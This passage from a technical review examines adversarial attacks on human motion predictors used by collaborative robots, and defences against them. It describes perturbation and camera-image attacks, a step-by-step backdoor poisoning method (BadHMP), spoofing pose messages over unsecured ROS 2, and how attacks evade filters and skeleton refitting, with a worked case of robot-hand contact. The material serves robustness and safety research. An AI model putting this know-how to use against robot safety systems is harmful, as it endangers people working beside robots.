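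Detector errors averaging 63 mm added roughly 1 mm of forecast error per millimetre of input error to two of the three models. By contrast, Duan and colleagues' attack on LTD moved the joints by about 3.2 mm on average and added 93 mm of forecast error at 400 milliseconds, or about 29 mm per millimetre. A model can therefore cope well with a mediocre camera system and still be easy to attack. The ratio of 29 to 1 is only indicative because the models and settings differ. A proper test would attack MotionConformer.

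Random noise is an even weaker substitute. Bermuth and colleagues point out that independent errors tend to average out over several frames, whereas a detector may make a forearm too short in every frame. An attacker goes further by choosing errors whose effects add up.

*Nonisotropic Gaussian Diffusion for Realistic 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2025) introduces SkeletonDiffusion, a stochastic predictor, and tests it on 3DPW with random noise of up to 2 cm added to a quarter of the observed joints. SkeletonDiffusion was among the most accurate models. BeLFusion, another model, also stayed accurate, but its forecast limbs stretched almost twice as much as SkeletonDiffusion's. Position error alone would not reveal this stretching, yet both adversarial evaluations measure the harm to forecasts mainly by position error.

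*EgoHMP*'s predictor remained fairly stable when researchers added noise to the head's movement, misaligned the sensors or removed parts of the scanned scene. None of these disturbances was computed to increase the predictor's error, so the result doesn't show how it would perform under an adversarial attack.

### Do graphs help and attention hurt?

Duan and colleagues suggest that a skeleton graph and training on action labels make a predictor more robust, and that attention makes it less robust. All three ideas are plausible, but the evidence is weak. They compared only a few convolution-based models, which differ in several ways at once, and their robustness ranking changes with the dataset and with epsilon.

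The explanation based on skeleton graphs doesn't fit LTD well. LTD learns its connections instead of following the skeleton, so a shifted ankle can affect the forecast for a wrist, and any robustness it has can't come from built-in anatomy. In Mao and colleagues' 2019 tests, the learned connections gave an average error of 38.4 mm at 400 milliseconds over four actions, compared with 71.0 mm for a version with fixed, pre-defined connections. HRI contains the same kind of graph network, so having a graph doesn't explain differences between the two models.

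Medina and Loh's results offer some support for the idea that graph networks in general are more robust. Under all their attacks on Human3.6M, error rose by a smaller percentage for the two graph networks without attention, STS-GCN and PGBIG, than for siMLPe, HRI and MMA. But the attacks changed PGBIG's input much less, and per millimetre of change it was the most sensitive model in the table. STS-GCN was the least sensitive per millimetre, although rotation and translation degraded its predictions the most.

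PGBIG's figures are doubtful for another reason. In Medina and Loh's evaluation, its clean error for walking at 400 milliseconds is 79.0 mm, while Guo and colleagues list 42.8 mm for the same model. At one second, the gap widens to 111.2 mm versus 58.9 mm. Differences in evaluation strategy are unlikely to explain this, because Medina and Loh's figures for HRI match the published ones almost exactly. Bermuth and colleagues reproduced PGBIG's published results from its released code. The model Medina and Loh attacked may therefore not have been running as intended, in which case its response to the attack is weak evidence of how graph networks behave.

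A model can be fragile without attention. siMLPe has none, and it did worse than both HRI and MMA, which use it. Attention could still contribute to fragility, since the errors of HRI and MMA nearly quadrupled at an epsilon of 0.01, and HRI's query depends on the latest frames, which suggests a mechanism. However, MMA applies attention at three levels of the body and did slightly better than HRI, which applies it at one.

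Comparing HRI with LTD doesn't isolate the effect of attention either, because HRI also uses a longer input history and feeds its predictions back in as input. A direct test would attack HRI while fixing its attention weights at their clean-input values. If the error fell sharply, the changing weights would be the cause, but if it stayed high, the cause would be the graph network, which also receives the perturbed last frames.

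The idea that action labels help rests on the version of TrajectoryCNN that also classifies the action. Learning to classify actions could plausibly make a network rely more on features of the whole movement and less on differences of a few millimetres in joint positions. But this version often mislabelled clean motions, so it had not learned such features very well. Training also varies from run to run, so establishing the effect would take several pairs of networks that differ only in whether they train on labels.

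Training data may matter more than any of these design features. EqMotion had looked uniquely fragile, but when Bermuth and colleagues retrained it from scratch on detector poses, its 400-millisecond error on such poses fell from 532 to 96.1 mm, slightly better than MotionConformer's 98.3 mm after the same training. Retraining also gave EqMotion data from Human3.6M, but its error on clean poses from that dataset was already low. *STEP* also points to training data as one factor for traffic predictors, though not the only one, since the fourth model did not follow the pattern.

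The ranking of models on clean input depends on the test. Under the usual protocol, the errors of HRI and siMLPe differ by at most 3 mm at one second. When Bermuth and colleagues retrained both to also forecast the person's movement across the room, the error was 233 mm for HRI, 178 mm for siMLPe, and 185 mm for ridge regression, a classic linear method. They also found mistakes in how the released code for MotionMixer and STS-GCN computes the score, and with these corrected, both models scored worse than published. A robustness ranking based on one protocol and one trained copy of each model could change just as easily.

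## Routes to the pose data and the effect on a robot working beside a person

In a robot that relies on cameras, a pose estimator finds a person's joints in each image. Another program combines two views, or an image and a depth map, into 3D coordinates and often smooths them. The motion predictor turns the coordinates into a forecast, which a planner or safety monitor uses to set the robot's speed. An attacker could interfere with the images, the coordinates or the recordings used to train the predictor.

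### Altering the coordinates

The attacks by Duan and colleagues and by Medina and Loh change motion-capture coordinates in a dataset. Doing the same to a running robot means altering the messages that carry the skeleton to the predictor. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), Parma, Tonola and colleagues connect a stereo camera to an industrial arm through ROS 2, a widely used system for passing messages between a robot's programs. ROS 2 doesn't authenticate or encrypt messages unless the operator turns on its security features, so an intruder on an unprotected network could publish false joint positions.

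That intruder would have simpler options than an adversarial perturbation. Feeding the predictor a skeleton standing motionless three metres away would mislead any predictor, and sending the robot a false command would bypass the predictor. Small, natural-looking changes make sense only if the attacker can access the pose data but not the robot's controls, and expects a person or a program to check the skeleton.

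The published attacks also start from a finished recording, while a live attacker has to keep up with the camera. Thumm and colleagues' predictor takes 4.7 milliseconds per forecast on a fast graphics card. Computing a gradient usually takes about three times as long as a forecast, so 50 rounds of projected gradient descent would take about 0.7 seconds. A new frame arrives every 40 milliseconds, which leaves time for two rounds per frame, or more with a smaller network.

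A live attacker also cannot revise frames that the predictor already has. If the predictor simply continues the latest velocity, shifts of $-e$ and $+e$ in the last two positions move a ten-frame forecast by $21e$. One frame later, the $+e$ belongs to the second-last position, so to cause an equally large error the attacker has to shift the new position by $-e$, which moves the forecast by $21e$ in the opposite direction. Averaging successive forecasts would cancel nearly all of this. To push the forecast the same way throughout ten frames, the attacker has to change the shift gradually from $-e$ to $+e$, which moves the forecast by at most $3.2e$. For a bound of 3.3 mm, that is 11 mm along each axis instead of 69 mm. Real networks are more complex, but a live attack would probably do less lasting harm than one would expect from the published figures.

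### Altering the camera images

An attacker can change the images so that the robot's own pose estimator produces wrong coordinates. In *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation* (September 2026), Mroczek and Kepski attacked four 2D pose estimators this way. Their attack needs only the estimated pose, not gradients. It adds strong random noise to a video frame, then refines the noise over 15 rounds. In each round, it tries 30 random variations of equal strength, keeps the one that moves the estimated pose furthest from the clean estimate, and slightly adjusts the overall strength. The result is the starting point for the next frame.

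Mroczek and Kepski tested the attack on sports videos and scored the poses by object keypoint similarity. This score is 1 when every joint is in the right place and falls towards 0 as the position errors grow relative to the person's size. They also passed the poses to an action recogniser.

| Pose estimator | Drop in similarity under attack | Action accuracy, clean | With random noise | Under attack |
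|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.132 | 79.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.149 | 73.5% | 72.4% | 66.3% |
| YOLO-Pose M | 0.080 | 76.8% | 72.5% | 69.9% |
| YOLO-Pose S | 0.115 | 71.7% | 65.3% | 57.9% |

For ResNet-50, similarity fell from 0.74 to 0.60. If the score treated every joint like a wrist, this would mean the typical error on an adult rose from roughly 9 to 11 cm. Random noise of the same strength lowered similarity a third as much for ResNet-50 and a fifth as much for MobileNetV2, so most of the drop came from the search for harmful noise.

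ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 depend on a separate detector that first draws a box around the person, and much of the drop in similarity under attack came from that detector missing the person. The average number of missed detections per video rose from 4.9 to 16.3 for ResNet-50 and from 8.6 to 21.6 for MobileNetV2. When Mroczek and Kepski supplied the boxes from the clean frames, the drop in similarity shrank by 59% for ResNet-50 and 43% for MobileNetV2.

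A missed detection is dangerous if the robot's software responds as if nobody is there. Thumm and colleagues' system treats a missed detection as unreliable input and continues with its previous forecast, which covers only 400 milliseconds. An attack that hides the person from such a system would mostly reduce the robot's working time.

Misleading a motion predictor through the camera would take more control than Mroczek and Kepski demonstrated. Their attack makes the pose wrong in any direction, whereas an attack on a forecast has to shift particular joints in particular directions. A second camera makes small, precise shifts harder to produce, though large errors are easy to cause, because a mismatch between the two images changes a joint's estimated distance. For a joint 2 metres from a stereo camera with lenses 12 cm apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, moving the joint one pixel sideways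 in both images shifts its estimated position by about 3 mm, but moving it one pixel in only one image changes its estimated distance by 48 mm.

The attack also needs write access to the video stream and up to 902 queries per frame. That many queries would take about 12 seconds at the speed of Thumm and colleagues' pose estimator, which needs 13 milliseconds per image. The noise changes pixels by about 8 brightness levels out of 255 on average, so an observer comparing the frames might well see grain. A printed pattern on clothing would remove the need for access to the video, but Mroczek and Kepski leave physical attacks to future work. They also didn't test 3D poses or motion predictors.

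### Poisoning the training data

A poisoning attack needs no access to the running robot. In *BadHMP* (2024), Xu, Wang and Chang assume the attacker supplies some of the predictor's training data and knows nothing about the network or how its owner will train it. The attack plants a backdoor in the predictor, which behaves normally until a particular movement, the trigger, appears in its input.

The trigger is a real movement of the left arm. To poison a training sequence, the attacker:

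1. takes a recording of another movement, such as walking, and rescales it to the bone lengths of the person in the training sequence
2. replaces that person's left arm with the rescaled arm in all 50 observed frames, attached at the person's own shoulder, and leaves the other joints alone
3. replaces the 25 future frames by starting from the last observed pose and moving every joint along its path in the rescaled recording.

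A network trained on enough of these sequences learns to predict the attacker's chosen future after the arm movement. By default, Xu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training sequences. The table gives errors in millimetres at 400 milliseconds. The last two columns show how far the forecast was from the attacker's target when the trigger was present.

| Model and dataset | Clean input, normal model | Clean input, poisoned model | Distance from target, normal model | Distance from target, poisoned model |
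|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD, Human3.6M | 62.4 | 62.2 | 121.0 | 4.8 |
| HRI, Human3.6M | 62.9 | 63.0 | 119.9 | 5.3 |
| LTD, CMU-Mocap | 44.4 | 44.1 | 120.2 | 5.0 |
| HRI, CMU-Mocap | 43.0 | 43.4 | 122.3 | 4.1 |

Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models are as accurate as normal ones on clean data. When the trigger is present, the poisoned LTD model's forecast is within 4.8 mm of the target, which puts it at least 116 mm from what the normal model would predict. The poisoned model can be this precise because every triggered sequence continues with the same movement, which is much easier to learn than the many ways real people continue.

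The attack also works with less poisoned data. With 2% of the sequences poisoned, LTD's predictions came within 12.4 mm of the target on Human3.6M, and HRI's came within 30.1 mm on CMU-Mocap. With 5% poisoned, the distances fell to 5.9 and 8.9 mm. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

Xu and colleagues argue that the poisoned sequences look natural because all the movement in them comes from real recordings. This is convincing for the trigger, whose bones keep their length, but less so for the future frames, because adding one body's joint movements to another body's pose preserves a bone's length only if the bone points the same way in both. For example, if the right forearm rises from level to 30 degrees above level in the recording but hangs straight down in the poisoned sequence, adding the movement shortens the hanging forearm from 250 to 129 mm.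 The published figures for bone-length change don't rule this out. At about 239 mm on Human3.6M, they are far too large for a change between frames and look more like average bone lengths.

The backdoor is the most practical of these attacks at run time, since somebody could activate it by moving an arm in front of the camera. But Xu and colleagues tested it only by inserting the exact arm movement into stored data. A person on camera would have to reproduce two seconds of movement closely enough to trigger the backdoor, and nobody has shown how accurate the reproduction must be.

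### Whether 3 mm survives noise and filtering

For a roughly linear predictor, the effects of detector noise and an adversarial perturbation on the forecast add together. A perturbation of about 3 mm therefore still shifts the forecast, even though it is much smaller than the 63 mm average error of the multi-camera detector in Bermuth and colleagues' tests.

Noise matters more because it limits how sensitive a useful predictor can be. If each position has an independent random error of 10 mm along an axis, the rule that continues the latest velocity for ten frames has a forecast error of $10\sqrt{11^2+10^2} \approx 149$ mm along that axis. That is more than twice the 69 mm error an attacker can cause within a 3.3 mm bound. The rule would be useless on camera data even without an attacker. A practical predictor therefore has to smooth its input, which also weakens the attack, so results on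 clean motion capture probably overstate the danger to a predictor trained on noisy data. The argument is weaker when a detector's errors persist from frame to frame, because a predictor can tolerate a constant offset and still react strongly to sudden changes.

A separate filter would remove only part of the perturbation. Averaging three successive frames reduces a shift that reverses at every frame to a third of its size, and independent noise to 58%. But it leaves all of a steady offset and two thirds of an oscillation that repeats every six frames, roughly the typical period under Duan and colleagues' penalised attack. The penalties that make a perturbation look natural also make it harder to filter out. Stronger smoothing would remove more but delay the data further. Even a three-frame average delays it by one frame, in which a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 80 mm. An attacker who changes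 the coordinates after the filter avoids it.

*Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) also finds that measurement noise makes forecasts less stable. The paper recommends that a predictor report more uncertainty when sensing gets worse, so the robot can keep a wider margin. A 3 mm shift would hardly look like worse sensing, so it would not cause the robot to widen its margin.

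### How robots use forecasts

The effect of a wrong forecast depends on whether the robot uses it to plan or to decide when to stop. *OmniRobotHome* (2026) describes a home robot platform that uses forecasts to give way before a person arrives. A bad forecast might make the robot retreat needlessly or get in the person's way. Forecast error is only a rough guide to such effects. Trajectron++, one of the predictors tested, had a larger error than the platform's own predictor, but the robot disrupted people less with it, although it also retreated more.

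In factories, a separate safety function usually controls when the robot stops. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a horizontal laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot slows as a person crosses the outer zone and stops when the person enters the inner one. The scanner does not use skeletal pose data, so an attack on that data cannot prevent this stop.

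The general method is speed and separation monitoring, which keeps enough distance for the robot to stop before a person can reach it. The requirements are in ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot cells, whose second edition ISO (2025) published in February 2025. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the new edition absorbs an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and makes its distance formulas binding. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* gives the minimum distance as

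$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped. $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for a body part reaching into the monitored zone before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot.

Monitors usually calculate $S_h$ from an assumed speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that another standard, ISO 13855, sets this speed at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, also assumes the walking speed for 3D detection zones. If such a monitor gets the person's position from a skeleton, a perturbation within a 3.3 mm bound can change the measured distance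 by at most 5.7 mm, which a sensible allowance for $Z_d$ would cover. The large errors arise only when a program extrapolates the person's movement.

The 2025 edition also has a cybersecurity clause of less than a page. Hartmann and colleagues say that it requires a threat assessment and measures against unauthorised access to the controls. Other clauses cover safe communication and checksums that reveal unauthorised changes to safety settings. These requirements address an intruder who alters messages, but they are less suited to a poisoned predictor. Its owner trains and installs it deliberately, so its files would pass a checksum. Home robots are outside the scope, since the companion standard, ISO 10218-1, excludes consumer products for domestic use.

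### A worked example with a 400-millisecond horizon

Suppose a robot arm moves towards a person's hand at 0.625 m/s. With Parma and colleagues' values, the arm takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s² for 0.25 seconds, so it stops after 0.4 seconds. It travels 94 mm before braking and 78 mm while braking, or 172 mm in total. In the same 0.4 seconds, the hand approaches at 1.2 m/s and covers 480 mm.

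Each monitor starts to stop the robot when the distance falls to the sum of the hand's expected approach, the robot's 172 mm and a 100 mm margin. The worst-case monitor uses an approach speed of 2 m/s for the hand. The other uses a forecast from LTD, whose average error at this horizon is about 60 mm on clean input and 155 mm under attack with an epsilon of 0.01. The example assumes that the forecast underestimates the hand's approach by the full average error.

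| Monitor | Expected approach (mm) | Robot starts to stop at (mm) | Gap after stopping (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case speed | 800 | 1,072 | 420 |
| Forecast, clean input | 420 | 692 | 40 |
| Forecast, attacked input | 325 | 597 | Contact, 55 too late |

With a clean forecast, the robot can work 38 cm closer to the hand than under the worst-case rule and still stop in time. Under attack, the hand touches the robot before it has stopped. In general,

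$$\text{gap after stopping} = \text{margin} - (\text{true approach} - \text{forecast approach}),$$

so contact requires the forecast to underestimate the approach by more than the margin. With a margin of 250 mm, the attacked forecast would leave a gap of 95 mm, and with a clean forecast the robot could still work 23 cm closer than under the worst-case rule in the table.

The robot starts to stop at different distances with the clean and attacked forecasts. The difference is 95 mm, which the hand and robot together cover in about 50 milliseconds. The attacker therefore needs to distort only one or two forecasts, but the error must be well timed and in the right direction. The robot would by then have slowed to about 0.11 m/s, so most of the impact would come from the hand's movement. The same error would be more serious with a heavier or faster robot, or if the hand were caught against a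 table.

The example also uses errors averaged over all joints. A hand usually moves more than the rest of the body, so its error could be much larger.

Worst-case monitors are safer but slow the robot down. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, a monitor that assumed the person moved at a constant 1.6 m/s held the robot to 15% of its planned speed on average. The robot completed 41 laps of its task, compared with 789 under a controller that extrapolates the person's measured acceleration. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that some monitors let a robot keep working with a person only about 20 cm away, as long as they can measure the person's pose continuously.

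Parma and colleagues' controller contains no neural motion predictor, but it could still be vulnerable because small shifts distort acceleration most. Duan and colleagues' plain attack changed acceleration by 5.5 m/s² on average. Extrapolating that change over 0.4 seconds would move the person's expected position by $\tfrac12 \times 5.5 \times 0.4^2 = 0.44$ m, well beyond the controller's margin of 0.25 m. The penalised attack's 0.7 m/s² would move it by only 6 cm. These figures assume no filtering and a change in acceleration along the line between person and robot.

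Even without an attacker, in a test on the real robot, the arm was sometimes still moving towards the person when the predicted distance was below the minimum, because the person's movement had changed too quickly. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin for such cases.

### What a statistical guarantee assumes

Instead of choosing a margin by hand, Thumm and colleagues calculate one from data. Their network forecasts ten frames, or 400 milliseconds, and also predicts how uncertain each joint's position is, as a covariance matrix $C$. On separate calibration data, they divide each forecast error by the predicted uncertainty and find the value $\alpha$ that covers 99.99% of these ratios. In operation, the system draws a sphere around each forecast joint with radius

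$$r = \alpha\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $C$, which gives the uncertainty in the least certain direction. The robot may continue only if its path avoids the space that the body could occupy according to these spheres.

The median sphere has a volume 7.6 times smaller than under the worst-case speed rule, and its radius is about half as large, at about 28 cm instead of 55 cm. A 28 cm sphere would still contain an error of 155 mm, so margins of this kind could absorb some attacks. But the radius comes from the network, so an attacker might find a perturbation that shrinks the sphere while shifting its centre.

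The guarantee holds only if new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. Adversarial inputs violate this condition because the attacker chooses them to cause large errors. Even if 99.99% of ordinary inputs are proven safe, an attacker can choose inputs from the remaining 0.01%.

Thumm and colleagues add a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and replaces them with earlier forecasts. It was very good at detecting pictures of tigers and motion with its frames in the wrong order. They did not test a perturbation of a few millimetres, which is much subtler. In their main safety test, the monitor removed only 2 of 436 failed forecasts, so it must have classified most of the failures as normal.

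They also estimate the rate of dangerous failures per hour:

$$\text{PFH}_D = N_h\, P(F)\, P(D\,|\,F)$$

$N_h$ is the number of safety checks per hour, here 900,000. $P(F)$ is the chance that a joint leaves its sphere at some point in a forecast, which happened in 1.3% of tests. $P(D\,|\,F)$ is the chance that such a failure leads to a dangerous contact. Its estimate comes from a simulation that placed the failed forecasts at random around a robot 265 billion times and produced four dangerous contacts. The resulting rate is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 99.999% confidence, if a person spends 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's path.

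Random placement is reasonable for accidental errors, but an attacker would wait until the person was close. If waiting raised $P(D\,|\,F)$ to just one in a million, the formula would give about 0.012 dangerous failures an hour, or one every 85 hours. Thumm and colleagues don't claim protection against attackers, and they say their bound is necessary but not sufficient for certification.

### Errors relative to the body and errors in the workspace

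The attack results on Human3.6M and CMU-Mocap do not measure distances from a robot, because the prepared data omits the person's position and heading. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 640 mm in 400 milliseconds. In the same time, someone turning on the spot at 60 degrees a second moves an outstretched hand, 700 mm from the axis, by about 290 mm. The prepared data leaves out both movements, although either could bring a person into contact with a robot.

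A robot needs coordinates in its own workspace. Tian and colleagues, for example, express the positions of both person and robot relative to the robot's base. A predictor that works this way must also forecast the body's overall path, which gives an attacker another target. An error in the hips' forecast path would shift every other joint. The tests on Human3.6M and CMU-Mocap don't show how large that error could become, so the 155 mm in the worked example is only an illustration.

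### Tests on working robots

No published study appears to have attacked a human motion predictor on a working robot. Duan and colleagues, Medina and Loh, and Xu and colleagues all used stored pose sequences, and Mroczek and Kepski used stored videos.

Researchers have tested motion forecasts on real robots without an attacker. In *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared several predictors on a robot working with people and found that forecasting improved both safety and efficiency. Thumm and colleagues ran their system on a robot arm with a depth camera, and in every trial the robot stopped before the operator could reach it. These trials show that a forecast can control a real robot, which makes an attack on the forecast plausible, but they don't show how much altered pose data would change the robot's speed or path.

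Such an experiment need not endanger anyone. Parma and colleagues compared their controllers by giving each the same recorded human movements. Researchers could run a real robot in an empty cell, once with the original recording and once with a perturbed copy, and measure how close the robot came each time to where the person would have been.

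## Defences for motion predictors

No published work appears to have tested a defence against adversarial perturbations on a human motion predictor. The evidence on defences comes from predictors of car and pedestrian paths and from action recognisers. A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers know about it, so each defence has to be judged against attackers who can adapt to it.

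### Training on attacked sequences

Adversarial training attacks the network while it is still learning. For each batch of training sequences, the program:

1. runs an attack such as projected gradient descent against the network in its current state
2. makes the network forecast from the attacked sequences
3. adjusts the network's parameters to bring those forecasts closer to the true future
4. moves on to the next batch and attacks the updated network.

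In symbols, with $\theta$ for the parameters, the loop looks for

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,Y\big)\Big]$$

Each round of the attack takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so a ten-round attack makes training about 11 times slower. Motion predictors train quickly enough for this to be practical. For example, Bermuth and colleagues trained MotionConformer in an hour on one graphics card.

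A linear predictor shows what the training changes. If the forecast of one coordinate is a weighted sum of past positions, with weights $w$, the largest error inside the bound is

$$|w\cdot X - Y| + \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

With perturbations bounded at 3.3 mm, an attack can add 69 mm of error to a predictor that continues the latest velocity for ten frames (weights of 11 and −10), but only about 11 mm to one that uses the average velocity. Adversarial training would therefore favour the average velocity unless it was nearly 60 mm less accurate on clean data. The resulting predictor would probably respond more slowly to sudden movements, which matter most for a nearby robot.

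Duan and colleagues recommend adversarial training but did not test it. They warn that a large epsilon can make the perturbed input inconsistent with the true future. At an epsilon of 0.05, the network would have to learn that joints jump back to their true paths at about 0.7 m/s after the last observed frame. They advise a smaller epsilon and suggest training on more varied and vigorous movement.

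The best evidence that the method can work on forecasts comes from research on vehicles. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) improved AgentFormer's performance on attacked data by 46%, while its performance on clean data fell by 3%. When they connected the hardened predictor to a planner, attacks no longer caused the serious accidents they had caused with the ordinary predictor.

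Basic adversarial training was not enough. AgentFormer draws random numbers to produce several possible futures, which obscures the gradient the attack needs, so Cao and colleagues replaced the random draw with its mean during the attack. They also trained on clean data alongside attacked data, penalised large changes in the network's internal encoding of the past, and added realistic artificial trajectories to the training set.

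Adversarial training can make a generative model ignore its input. In a side experiment, a network trained to complete handwritten digits from adversarially perturbed top-left quarters drew the same digit whatever the quarter showed. A stochastic motion predictor could fail in the same way, producing natural movements unrelated to what the person was doing. Measuring average accuracy on clean data would reveal this failure, but testing whether the movements look natural would not.

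Diao and colleagues train action recognisers on a mixture of natural and unnatural attacked motions. They expect the natural ones to improve accuracy and robustness, and the unnatural ones, which are more aggressive, to improve robustness. In *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2022) add a defence to an already trained recogniser, also using attacks drawn from natural motion, and report no loss of accuracy. Both methods could carry over to motion predictors, provided each altered past motion still fits the future motion used as the correct answer.

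An informed attacker would look for changes missing from the training, such as a turn of the whole body.

### Rejecting implausible sequences

A program can check each pose sequence before the predictor uses it, and reject those whose bones change length or whose joints have too much jerk. This check doesn't require access to the predictor's parameters or retraining the predictor.

Limits on bone-length error are hard to choose because they must accept unaltered data. On clean motion capture, a limit of a fraction of a millimetre would work. But with camera data, a pose estimator may make a forearm too short in every frame, and a check against the person's measured bone lengths would reject that data. Checking only for changes in bone length between frames would accept it, but would also accept any constant stretching by an attacker.

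False alarms are also a problem, even at a low rate. At 25 checks a second, a rate of 0.1% means one false alarm every 40 seconds on average. If the robot stops each time, the operator will probably loosen the limits. An attacker who only wants to halt production could trigger the alarm deliberately.

### Repairing the input

A program can repair a suspicious sequence instead of rejecting it. *A generic diffusion-based approach for 3D human pose prediction in the wild* (2022) uses a diffusion model to fill in missing joints and frames and correct inaccurate ones before the sequence is passed to any pose predictor. The model was designed for ordinary sensing errors, not for perturbations that an attacker has chosen to survive the repair.

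Simple temporal filters have the same weakness. Cao and colleagues say that earlier defences for vehicle predictors, including trajectory smoothing and data augmentation, work less well against attacks designed to counter them. If the filter is a matrix $K$, the predictor receives $KX'$, and the attacker only has to multiply the gradient at the predictor's input by $K^\top$. This concentrates the perturbation in slow changes that pass through the filter.

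Another kind of repair refits a rigid skeleton to the observed joints. *DPoser* (2023), for example, finds plausible body poses that match noisy joint positions while keeping the body's shape constant. Refitting removes changes in bone length but not harmful changes in joint angle.

Suppose a person holds one arm still, with the elbow at the origin and a 250 mm forearm pointing straight up. The attacker shifts the wrist by −3.3 mm both sideways and vertically in the second-to-last frame, and by +3.3 mm along both axes in the last. The refit keeps the forearm's direction and restores its length to 250 mm.

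| | Attacked wrist (mm) | Forearm length | Wrist after refitting (mm) | Forearm length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-last frame | (−3.3, 246.7) | 246.7 | (−3.3, 250.0) | 250 |
| Last frame | (3.3, 253.3) | 253.3 | (3.3, 250.0) | 250 |

Refitting makes the bone rigid, but the forearm still swings by 1.5 degrees between the frames. If the predictor continues the latest velocity for ten frames, the attack without refitting puts the wrist 69 mm too high and 69 mm too far to the side, which is 98 mm from its correct position. Refitting removes the vertical error but leaves the sideways error unchanged.

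At 25 frames a second, the attack adds an acceleration of about 6.2 m/s² if the wrist was in its true position before these two frames. That is less than the 7.9 m/s² peak of the ordinary hand swing described earlier, so an acceleration limit that accepts the swing would not catch the attack. An attacker who knew about the refit would perturb joint angles directly, so there would be no stretching for the refit to repair.

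### The same quantities on both sides

Attackers already constrain the quantities that a defender can check. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* constrains bone length, joint angle and speed partly because violating these limits would make an attack easy to detect.

| Quantity | In an attack | In a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Bone length | Penalty on changes, or a reset after each step | Reject changing bones, or refit the skeleton |
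| Acceleration and jerk | Temporal loss | Reject abrupt motion, or filter it |
| Joint angles | Projection within joint limits | Reject impossible poses |
| Similarity to real motion | Guidance from a diffusion model | Repair by a diffusion model |

If a defender rejects any sequence in which a measure $c(X')$ exceeds a limit $\tau$, an informed attacker adds the constraint $c(X') \le \tau$ and runs the search again. The check still helps if the best attack that passes it does less damage. Duan and colleagues' penalties removed about a third of the error that their attack added to LTD's forecasts, so a check that forced an attacker's sequences to be equally smooth and rigid might reduce the error by a similar amount.

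A real check would probably achieve less, because the defender, unlike the attacker, does not have the original motion for comparison. The penalised attack changed acceleration by only about 0.7 m/s² on average. A limit on acceleration has to allow for everything people do, including jumps and heel strikes, so it would also allow much larger changes than this.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing runs the predictor on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and takes the mean or median of the forecasts. A perturbation that works only at one precise input should lose much of its effect. The method can be applied without knowing the predictor's design.

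In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested this defence on two vehicle predictors, averaging 20 forecasts. They added noise either to the car's positions or to its control inputs, from which a motion model computed a new path. The table gives average errors in metres on recordings of German roundabouts, with noise equivalent to 0.25 m and attacks limited to 0.5 m.

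| Smoothing | Trajectron++, clean | Trajectron++, attacked | ADAPT, clean | ADAPT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 5.562 | 0.537 | 0.654 |
| Noise on positions | 0.341 | 1.610 | 1.504 | 1.563 |
| Noise on controls | 0.533 | 3.025 | 0.494 | 0.552 |
| Noise on positions, also in training | 0.300 | 1.251 | 1.174 | 1.173 |
| Noise on controls, also in training | 0.376 | 0.538 | 0.647 | 0.676 |

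Adding noise to the controls during both training and testing cut Trajectron++'s error under attack by 90% but more than tripled its error on clean data. For ADAPT, adding noise to the controls only at test time gave the best result on both attacked and clean data, whereas noise on positions nearly tripled the clean error. Schumann and colleagues expected control noise to have an advantage because it is less likely to produce paths that no car could drive. The equivalent for a skeleton would be smooth noise on joint angles, which leaves bone lengths unchanged.

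Some pose predictors can tolerate noisy coordinates. In *Context-aware Human Motion Prediction* (2019), forecast errors rose gradually as random noise increased to a standard deviation of 50 mm. Training a predictor on a pose estimator's output also helps it handle the estimator's errors. Bermuth and colleagues did this with MotionConformer, using about two hours of output, and lowered its error at one second from 228 to 177 mm.

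However, averaging cannot help a predictor that is already linear, because the noise cancels out:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\cdot(X'+\text{noise})\big] = w\cdot X'$$

Smoothing at test time can only reduce the part of the error that comes from a model's nonlinear response, so an attacked forecast from a linear model would be exactly as wrong as before. Smoothing may therefore do little for siMLPe, which is close to linear and was among the most fragile models in Medina and Loh's tests.

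### What a certificate covers

Smoothing can also provide a certificate, a mathematical limit on how far any perturbation of a given size can move the smoothed forecast. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, apply this to the paths of pedestrians, each represented by a single point on the ground. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbation has an L2 norm of at most $R$, the median forecast $\tilde f$ of each coordinate satisfies

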